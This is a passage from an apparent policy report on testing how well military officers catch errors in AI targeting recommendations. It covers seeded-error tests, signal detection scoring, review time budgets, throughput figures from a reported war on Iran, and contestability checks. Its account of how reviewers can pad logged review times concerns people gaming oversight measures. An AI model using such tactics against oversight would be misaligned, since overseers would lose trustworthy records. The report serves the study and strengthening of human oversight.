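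Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed almost as rare as before. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and the miss rate was much lower than in the clinic. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the experiment as evidence that radiologists miss as many as 30 percent of rare targets.

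A test in which half the files are wrong will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. It can still be worth running, because it needs far fewer files, and a unit that does badly when errors are common will probably do worse when they are rare. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the unit may still miss errors when they are rare.

Testers should record what reviewers open and write down as well as what they decide, because the decision alone doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, an officer who never opened the drone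 footage needs different help from one who watched it and mistook families for fighters.

### Scoring with d′

The catch rate and the false rejection rate depend partly on how willing a reviewer is to say no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study people looking for faint or rare things, separates that willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong. It assumes that each file arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong files arouse more on average, and that the reviewer rejects any file above a personal threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong files and for correct ones, in standard deviations:

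d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer who rejects 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of correct ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A reviewer who rejects at random rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate, so their d′ is 0 whether that rate is 5 percent or 95 percent.

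Reviewer B in the earlier example, with rates of 40 and 1.1 percent, has a d′ of about 2.0, almost as high as that of the reviewer with rates of 80 and 10 percent. B is nearly as good at telling the files apart but wants much stronger grounds before rejecting one. More training in reading images might do little for B. It might help more to find out why B is so reluctant to reject files. For example, a superior may question every refusal.

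d′ doesn't show the consequences of B's reluctance. With the same recommendations, the other reviewer would have a residual error rate of 2.4 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for B. An assessor should therefore report both rates next to d′. Also, z has no finite value at 0 or 100 percent, so Chen and Howe added half an error to the count for observers who had made no false alarms.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

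Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent, so the unit's true miss rate could be as low as one error in ten or as high as more than one in three. If the same test included 270 correct files and the reviewers rejected 27, the false rejection rate would be 10 percent, with an interval of about 7 to 14 percent. The d′ would be 2.1, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. If a second unit caught 20 of 30 errors, the difference between the units could easily be due to chance.

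Showing that misses are rare takes more seeded errors. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a unit's miss rate is below 5 percent, testers need at least 59 seeded errors, and the unit must catch them all. A unit that missed 5 percent of errors would catch 59 in a row with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. If the testers want to allow one miss, they need 93 seeded errors.

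These numbers are hard to reach with a realistic mix of correct and wrong files. If one file in ten is wrong, 59 seeded errors require 590 files, or about 98 hours of work at ten minutes each. If one in a hundred is wrong, they require 5,900 files. A unit can share the files among its reviewers and report a figure for the whole unit if it uses enough different errors. Ten officers who each review the same three altered files give 30 answers, but those answers cover only three mistakes, and one unusually obvious mistake would raise the score by a third.

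### What airports do with planted threats

Threat image projection is the nearest thing to a seeded-error test in routine use. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the X-ray machine superimposes a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife on the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), a message appears when the screener spots the projected threat, doesn't react in time, or raises an alarm about a bag without a projected threat.

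The planted threats make targets less rare, give screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats, and produce a score. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 percent of planted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent.

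Such a score needs a lot of data to measure an individual reliably. A University of Basel thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes a study by Buser, Schwaninger, Rehor and Sterchi, who analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, as long as the threats weren't too easy. The standard formula relating reliability to test length gives only about 0.4 for 30 threats. If targeting officers varied in the same way, 30 seeded errors each would be too few to rank them.

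In the same study, the scores predicted the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is the best evidence that performance on planted cases carries over to real ones, though it comes from a task where a person looks at one picture for a few seconds.

Reviewers can also sometimes tell that a case was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 8 percent of images of bags and 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray. The researchers conclude that the method still serves its purpose because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic, but they warn that a screener may learn to look for projection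 flaws instead of weapons.

### Whether to tell reviewers

Officers in an exercise know they are being tested, but testers can still hide how many files contain errors, which files they are, and what kinds of errors to expect. Testers could also hide the test itself by using a separate queue that looks like daily work.

Secret tests give a better picture of normal behaviour, since officers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. But secrecy is hard to maintain because officers talk to each other, and those who discover a secret test may stop trusting the files or the people who set it. Being open about testing also makes it easier to get honest explanations afterwards, which testers need to learn why an error got through.

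Volunteers in Chen and Howe's study searched noisy images for a shape that stood in for a tumour. In one arrangement, two people searched the same images, 4 percent of which contained the target. In the other, one person searched, and the researchers added images that all contained the target, which raised the share to 44 percent. Chen and Howe told the volunteers about the added images, reasoning that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. In the first of two experiments, people who knew about the extra targets took 22.8 seconds on average before declaring an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds in the other arrangement. In the second, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without (d′) stayed about the same.

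The two arrangements differed in the number of observers as well as in the planted targets, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of telling people. They do suggest that planted targets can make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at spotting real targets. If a targeting unit starts planting errors and its catch rate rises, it should check whether its false rejection rate has risen too.

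Dong and colleagues warned their raters that the assistant could be wrong and told them to "verify, don't copy", but didn't say that they had planted errors. For targeting, it seems reasonable to tell reviewers that seeded files exist but not which ones they are. *Known Good, Known Bad* suggests also comparing people under neutral instructions with people explicitly asked to look for errors. If a unit's officers catch 80 percent of the errors when asked to look for them but only 40 percent when doing their normal job, they are able to catch more errors than they normally do.

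### Better software leaves harder errors

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are between people who look very much alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how this affects the people who check the matches.

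The researchers collected false matches from four commercial face recognition algorithms and sorted them into bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. When the algorithms compare different people, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons score as high as the pairs in the lowest band, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million score as high as those in the highest. The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, with no time limit.

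Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 percent in the highest, and d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also failed to accept a third of the genuine matches, partly because the researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. The catch rate, which was 79 percent in the hardest band, does not reflect the genuine matches they failed to accept.

The stricter setting is still safer overall. Among a million comparisons of different people, about 900 would fall in the lowest band, and at the measured rate reviewers would let about 77 of them through. Only about 9 would fall in the highest band, and reviewers would let about 2 through. So if a targeting unit's catch rate drops after a software update, its officers may be as good as before but face harder errors. It is more dangerous for a unit to keep testing with the old software's mistakes, because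 it will then overestimate how well its officers check the new software. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model or its supplier changes.

The choice of software also mattered. The four algorithms had comparable accuracy, but d′ in the hardest band ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across them. An army choosing between two targeting systems could run the same comparison and choose the one whose mistakes its officers catch more often. However, the face study used only three false matches per band for each algorithm, and the researchers deliberately picked the most similar pairs, so a few lookalikes could account for some of the differences.

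### Deference in a military task

Targeting officers see the algorithm's answer, unlike the volunteers in the face study, so a seeded-error test has to measure whether the officers defer to it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and only some of the aircraft's features visible. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

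People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds where they could. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had about a 20 percent probability of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. The switching rate doesn't quite support that interpretation, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. Override rates, which count how often people reject advice rather than adopt it, have the same weakness.

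For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analyzed right and wrong advice separately and used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

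Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds counted, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the advice was correct in many of the rounds counted. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The intervals around these estimates, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap.

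Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of the rounds. Those figures are hard to interpret because the analysis, described as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, seems to have also included rounds where the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice in total, and the paper counts 516. If so, a cadet who had the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would be counted as rejecting good advice.

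The same problem would make deference look rarer than it was, since a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake couldn't switch to it. But it probably doesn't explain why cadets switched from correct answers to wrong ones less often than the public did. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options. Cadets must therefore have started with a correct answer more often, which gave them more chances to switch to a wrong one.

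It is less clear why they did so. Kahn and colleagues point to West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, but acknowledge that they didn't test that explanation. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in training. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a reputation they couldn't check, although the researchers present this as well-calibrated trust. A targeting test could likewise change the system's description while keeping the file the same, to see whether officers read less closely when they believe the system is proven.

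The error rate for a unit in a war would probably be higher than 8.3 percent. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more such errors with a system that is consistently accurate. The cadets also formed their own view before they received the machine's advice, while an analyst who opens a file that software selected has no earlier view to defend.

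### Noticing an error without acting on it

Dong and colleagues measured noticing and deciding separately. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own rating. The AI's scores included the 26 planted errors that had survived screening, each at least two points away from the AI's original score on a five-point scale.

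Raters disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and with 10 percent of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. A targeting test that plants only gross errors, such as a hospital marked as a barracks, will therefore produce a better score than one with smaller errors.

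Noticing the errors had little visible effect on the ratings. People revised their own score in 21 percent of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17 percent after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. In their set-up, that was often the right response, because a rater whose score for the video was already sensible had no reason to move it towards or away from a bad suggestion. But someone looking only at the revisions would have concluded that the raters hardly noticed the errors.

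A reviewer can notice an error without stopping a potentially fatal strike. For example, an analyst might write "image may be old" in a comment field, but the file still moves on to the commander and the strike goes ahead. Testers should therefore ask reviewers to record any doubts separately from their decision, and follow each file seeded with an error to the end of the chain. Some doubts will be lost between the analyst and the commander, and the test should show at which step.

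### Errors that a test can miss

Seeding one kind of error may not make people more alert to another. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searched bags for a water bottle, which appeared in 44 percent of them, and a gun, which appeared in 1 percent. Finding bottles often did not make them better at finding the gun. By analogy, officers who are often tested with old photographs may become quicker at checking dates but no better at noticing a family in the building. Testers should report a catch rate for each type of error, although this makes the sample for each one smaller.

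Short blocks in which errors are common temporarily help reviewers catch rare ones. In another experiment that Chen and Howe review, researchers interrupted a long search for rare targets with blocks in which half the images contained a target, and told people after each answer whether they were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and other work suggests that the effect fades within a few dozen images. A unit might use such a block as a warm-up before a shift, but it shouldn't score reviewers on the files that come right after it.

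Reviewers also learn to recognize test files. If every seeded file comes from last year's campaign, or one tester always misspells the same district, officers will notice the pattern without meaning to. Ghanem advises treating the set of test cases as sensitive and changing it regularly. An assessor can check for this problem by asking officers after a session to guess which files were seeded. If they can identify altered files that they approved, or unaltered files that came from the testers, they are recognizing the test by something other than the planted error.

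Testers can seed only the errors they think of. They can widen the range by asking people from other units to invent mistakes and by collecting errors the software has made. Comparing the miss rates on real and seeded errors gives Ghanem's ratio for correlated failure, but the unit must first find the real errors, including the ones its reviewers approved.

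## Setting and checking the time available for each review

A seeded-error test shows what reviewers catch in the time the testers give them. To know whether the result holds in a working headquarters, an assessor has to find out how long reviewers there have for each file. The assessor also needs a standard to compare that time with, such as a review time budget, which is the minimum working time a reviewer must have for one recommendation. The unit sets this budget in advance for each class of case.

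### Dividing the day by the number of files

The time available is simple to calculate:

time per file = reviewers on duty × time each spends reviewing / number of files

Suppose a headquarters staffs one legal post round the clock, and the adviser in that post sees every file. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 1,000 targets a day the adviser has about 86 seconds for each.

| Targets a day | One legal post | Ten legal posts |
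|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the adviser spends the whole shift reviewing files. At 1,000 targets a day, an adviser who spends 70 percent of the shift on files has 60 seconds for each one. Staffing ten posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes at least 30 lawyers, not counting cover for leave. One of the Lavender officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each review, close to the time a single post would have at 5,000 targets a day.

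An assessor has to calculate the time available separately for each role. The analysts might have the warehouse file for a day, the lawyer for 14 minutes and the commander for one minute. Adding these times together would hide how short the commander's review was.

### What the reported numbers count

Calculating the time available for each review requires the number of files that reviewers saw, but most published figures for the American war on Iran count something else. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The defence website War on the Rocks also gives a figure of about 1,000 for that day, but it refers to targets that Central Command generated and prioritized. If both descriptions were right, US forces struck nearly everything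 the system proposed, and reviewers rejected very little. It seems more likely that one of them describes the number loosely. Planners may also have reviewed many of these targets weeks before the war, so the first day's pace can't show how long anyone spent on them.

The pace then fell. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That is about 342 a day, or 324 a day excluding the first 1,000 targets, which fits the CSIS estimate.

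The figure of 5,000 targets a day describes Maven's capacity. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on an interview with Katrina Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain to an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book. Some retellings present this capacity as a number of strikes. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, for example, says American forces hit a thousand targets a day and then 5,000. At 5,000 a day, they would have passed the White House's 38-day total on the third day.

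The goal of 1,000 an hour has also been reported in different ways. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) describes a team of 20 or fewer identifying and striking 1,000 targets in an hour. With 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per target, which must cover everything from detection to approval.

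A senior targeting officer could reportedly process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The figure appears in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by benvanroo, who co-founded a defence AI company. He cites Wikipedia's article on Project Maven, so it is safer to treat the figure as a reported estimate than as a measurement. It is also unclear what the officer did in those 45 seconds. Manson told GZERO Media about an army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged the targets.

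The number of people who reviewed targets for Iran isn't public, so nobody outside the US military can calculate a review time from these figures. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Newsmax reports. The best-known staffing figure, about 20 people matching a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, comes from Probasco's account of exercises by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. At 342 targets a day, one legal post would have had about four minutes for each target, and ten posts about 42 minutes. Public evidence doesn't rule out either. If the reviewers refused any targets, they must have handled more files than there were strikes.

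### Surges and queues

A monthly average hides the busiest days, when reviewers have the least time per file and handle the most files. Suppose a single legal post receives 1,000 files on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. The adviser has 86 seconds per file on Monday and 14.4 minutes on Tuesday. The average of the two days is almost eight minutes, but ten out of every eleven files get only 86 seconds. An assessor should ask what share of files got the full time budget.

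Files also arrive unevenly within a day, and some have to wait. For one reviewer, if files arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard formula is:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes ten minutes on average, a file waits 23 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70 percent of the time, 40 minutes at 80 percent, and more than three hours at 95 percent. Although the reviewer at 95 percent still has some free time, an aircraft may be waiting for the decision, and the reviewer can keep up only by shortening the reviews.

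Experiments on missile control suggest a similar limit. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers proposed that performance drops sharply once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. A separate experiment with 42 students did not confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles one person could manage. Reviewing a file is also different work from redirecting a missile. A limit of 70 percent is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption, which a targeting unit would have to test.

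### How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

People tend to rely more on AI when they are under time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, calls the evidence for this robust and cites seven studies. The effect isn't always large. In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. Like the switching rate in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, this weight doesn't distinguish between good and bad advice.

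*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people played doctors, following a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation before they decided, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Participants under time pressure followed wrong recommendations more often when the advice came first, as it usually does for targeting reviewers, than in the other arrangements. People without time pressure showed no such difference.

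An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After participants had worked with the timer, their behaviour stayed much the same without it. If officers react similarly, habits they pick up during a surge could last into quieter weeks, so an assessor should also test a unit after a surge.

More time doesn't always help. Swaroop and colleagues cite one experiment in which a longer time limit made people less likely to stick with the AI's answer, but in another, on annotating clinical records, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them. It may also matter whether people get the time before or after they see the AI's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites findings that people rely on AI more when they have little time to look at the case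 before the advice, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

Two experiments used tasks closer to those in a military headquarters. In the first, reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 students to choose which Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect in flight to a newly discovered target. The students worked from a printed table of missiles, targets and deadlines. In one of their two trials, symbols on the sheet also showed an algorithm's ranking of the possible missiles. For half the students, a piece of intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account made its top choice wrong.

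The students decided much faster with the ranking, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024), and they took no longer to decide. That p-value is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers used a test for paired answers, and different students seem to have seen the right and wrong rankings. Cummings and Guerlain still left the ranking out of their next prototype because of the risk. The prototype would show operators the available missiles and let them choose.

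In the other experiment, described in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly from MIT, match missiles to missions. Participants could match them by hand or ask the software for a plan. In the calm version, they had five minutes. In the rushed version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would use the software (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4), and their scores were not significantly worse.

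The best score in the rushed version came from someone who trusted the software's plan and then reassigned two missiles. Relying on the software was a good strategy in this experiment because its plans always satisfied the basic constraints, though they were seldom the best possible. Targeting officers have no guarantee that the recommendations they review will satisfy such constraints.

### Deriving a budget from the catch rate

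None of these experiments establishes how many minutes a reviewer needs for a targeting file. A unit can find its own figure by running the seeded-error test with several time limits, assigned at random. If officers set their own pace, they will probably spend the longest on the hardest files, and extra time could then appear to make their reviews less accurate.

The results might look like this invented example:

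| Time per file | Errors caught, isolated radar | Errors caught, warehouse in a town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55% | 20% |
| 3 minutes | 80% | 40% |
| 6 minutes | 86% | 62% |
| 12 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 88% | 83% |

If the command requires reviewers to catch at least 80 percent of errors, they need 3 minutes for the radar and 12 for the warehouse. If it requires 90 percent, none of these limits is long enough, and more time would probably help little because the curves have almost flattened. The unit would have to try something else, such as giving reviewers better evidence or adding a second reviewer. The curves don't show whether 80 percent is acceptable, so someone with authority over the strikes has to decide that and sign the decision. They might reasonably require a higher percentage where a mistake could kill many civilians.

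Testers should also record false rejections at each time limit. They need enough seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the true rate could be as low as about 71 percent. They would have to catch 88 for the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie above 80 percent. Using 100 seeded errors for every cell of the table would take 1,000 in total, plus the correct files. A unit with fewer could start with two or three time limits close to the time it expects to have for each review.

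Timing the steps of a review gives a quicker, rougher check. Suppose the warehouse file contains 600 words of text and two minutes of drone footage. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the text takes two and a half minutes. Opening the lease and the intercepts and comparing their dates might take another three. With the footage, the total is seven and a half minutes, and a reviewer new to the case who approves it faster than that has probably skipped something. The unit can't use this figure as its time budget, though, because a reviewer who takes longer may still miss the error.

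Once it has a budget, the unit can work out how many posts it needs:

posts = files per day × budget / (24 hours × share of time spent reviewing)

If each review is allotted 12 minutes and reviewers are busy 70 percent of the time, 1,000 files a day require 12 posts and 5,000 require 60. A high number of strikes therefore doesn't prove that review was careless, since a force with enough lawyers could give every file its 12 minutes. A force with two posts can handle only 168 files a day, so it needs a rule for any beyond that. The rule could be to hold the file, bring in another reviewer, or have a named commander record an exception, which an assessor can later count.

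### The proposed five-second minimum

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that all US armed forces wait at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships, but not defences against incoming munitions. Commanders could waive it when operations required.

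The five-second figure comes largely from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars. By ARI's account, drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a basic picture of the situation. Their understanding improves with more time up to about seven seconds, but little after that. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. ARI uses these studies because there is little research on weapons operators.

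The comparison is reasonable for an operator watching a radar screen, who like a driver has to look up, recognize what is happening and react, but it doesn't carry over well to reading a target file. A driver can usually see the hazard through the windscreen, while an officer reviewing the warehouse may have to open another document to learn that the intercepted phone belongs to the tenant's cousin. The driver's improvement levels off at seven seconds, but the officer can read only about 20 words in five seconds and won't have finished the first paragraph by seven.

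ARI's other evidence doesn't fill the gap. It bases its upper limit of about ten seconds on research in which delaying position updates by that long made it harder to tell friend from foe. The delays made the information out of date, so the research doesn't show that spending ten more seconds thinking about current information does any harm. ARI also cites a Patriot air defence battery that shot down a friendly Tornado jet in the 2003 Iraq war. The operator had less than ten seconds, and ARI concedes that a five-second minimum might not have saved the aircraft.

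The rule would also have little effect on a headquarters like those in the Iran campaign. At five seconds each, one post could approve 17,280 targets a day, more than the White House counted in 38 days. Even the 20-second reviews in the Lavender account would satisfy it. Because the rule measures only elapsed time, an officer could also spend all five seconds looking at a different file.

The proposal would still help when a machine's recommendation arrives with permission to fire at once, because it would prevent instant approval. ARI presents the five seconds as a minimum and says that forces can require longer when many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. But a legal minimum could become the normal review time, much as Dorsey fears that a casualty threshold shapes the decisions made below it.

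### The case for speed

People can die because a review takes too long. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a 12-minute legal review may end too late to protect the people its missiles would hit. According to Klare, US officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep disabling Iranian forces before those forces could recover. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls time the most compelling measure of how well AI works in targeting. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene.

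These are good reasons to allow less time for reviewing a launcher, but weaker reasons to rush the review of a target that will still be there tomorrow, such as a building or a factory. The White House total for Iran includes 1,450 industrial targets. A commander may want to hit a factory on the first night, but staff can begin reviewing it days earlier.

Some defensive engagements leave no time for review. ARI gives the example of Trophy, a system that protects vehicles by intercepting incoming rockets within milliseconds. People can't approve each shot, so the checking has to happen beforehand, when they test the system and decide where it may operate. This exception covers intercepting a rocket but wouldn't justify attacking the building it came from without review.

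Supporters of AI also argue that it gives people more time to think. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it before such software. This is an estimate from an interview, but the problem it describes is plausible. At that ratio, an analyst who spent an hour on a target had less than two minutes for analysis. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend the whole hour thinking about one target, or review more than 30 targets with no more time for each than before.

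Nobody has published figures showing which of these happened. Benvanroo, who worked with Project Maven from 2018 to 2020, observes that its publicly reported value is overwhelmingly about throughput, which suggests that much of the saved time went into handling more targets. In a study of military planning for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that AI can make staff work faster and less labour-intensive while preserving human judgement. Their cases concern ammunition supply and air tasking, and the study doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Checking the software also takes up some of the time it saves. In 2024 evaluations cited by War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, though Maven may have improved since.

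Benvanroo proposes fixing the time available and comparing the quality of targeting with and without a language model, which could settle part of this argument. In the invented example, reviewers needed 12 minutes to catch 80 percent of the errors in warehouse files. If better software let them catch as many in six minutes, the unit could halve the time allowed for each review and check twice as many files to the same standard. If they still caught only 62 percent in six minutes, as they did with the old software, the unit would have no grounds for shortening reviews.

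### What screen-time logs miss

A decision support system can record when an officer opened a file and when they approved it. An assessor can use that log to find reviews that were impossibly short. A long review is harder to interpret, because the officer may have been reading closely, talking on the phone or working on something else. The log can also make a careful review look hasty, for example when two officers discussed the target over a paper map before either opened the file.

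More detailed logs have similar gaps. Boussemart and colleagues recorded participants' mouse actions and looked for changes in three sequences that made up about 85 percent of those actions. They found no significant difference between the calm and rushed conditions. But when asked afterwards, several participants said that they should have used the software when the orders changed and that they had been under too much pressure to think straight, which the logs had not shown. The students in the Tomahawk experiment took about as long over wrong rankings as over right ones, so their decision times did not reveal the extra mistakes.

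Logs also become less reliable once officers know that someone will judge them by the recorded times. An officer who has to spend 12 minutes on each file can open five at once and approve them all an hour later, and the log will show an hour for each. Officers can get around a 12-minute lock on the approval button the same way. The assessor can check for files open at the same time and count the overlapping minutes only once. It also helps to record which documents the officer opened, how long the queue was, and how far into the shift the review took place.

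Some checking has to happen in person. During an exercise, an observer can sit beside a sample of reviewers and compare what they do with what the log records. Just after an approval, the observer can also cover the screen and ask the officer when the latest image of the warehouse was taken. If the officer doesn't know, the file may have been open for the full 12 minutes without anyone checking the date.

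## Testing whether a reviewer can contest a recommendation

An officer with 12 minutes for the warehouse file may still be unable to do anything about a mistake in it, for example because the intercepts are on a network she has no account for, or because the file comes back an hour after she refuses it. Contestability is how far a reviewer can inspect, question, correct and reject an output without being penalised or disrupting the workflow. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for authorised staff's ability to reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. It lists the ability to see which data and model version shaped the output as a separate requirement. The paper is conceptual and doesn't propose a way to measure either.

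An assessor can test the four abilities separately, because a unit may have some and lack others.

| Ability | Test in an exercise | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Ask the reviewer to bring up the original image, the intercepts and their dates | Share of decisions in which the reviewer opened source data; time needed to reach it |
| Question | Ask for an innocent explanation and for a fact that would change the output | Share of files with a rival explanation; share of queries answered before the decision |
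| Correct | Have the reviewer fix a planted mistake, then search for the old value | Share of corrections that reach the database; share of later recommendations that still use the old value |
| Reject | Have the reviewer refuse a target, then follow it | Share of objections upheld; share of rejected targets that return unchanged; rejections by junior and senior staff |

These indicators are proposals. No published study appears to report them for a targeting unit, so nobody knows what a normal value would be.

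### Inspecting the evidence

A log can show whether a reviewer opened the source data before approving a recommendation, but an average over all files may overstate how carefully reviewers check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company check the work of a web-browsing AI agent. Several looked into the details only when something in the result seemed wrong. If targeting officers do the same, they will inspect plausible mistakes least. Testers should therefore plant errors in files that look routine and count how often reviewers open the source data for those files.

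Testers also need to measure how long officers take to reach the evidence. If an officer spends four minutes getting a transcript out of another system, she has used a third of a 12-minute budget before she starts reading. If an officer never gets access, testers have to count that as a failure, because excluding the worst cases would make the median time misleadingly short.

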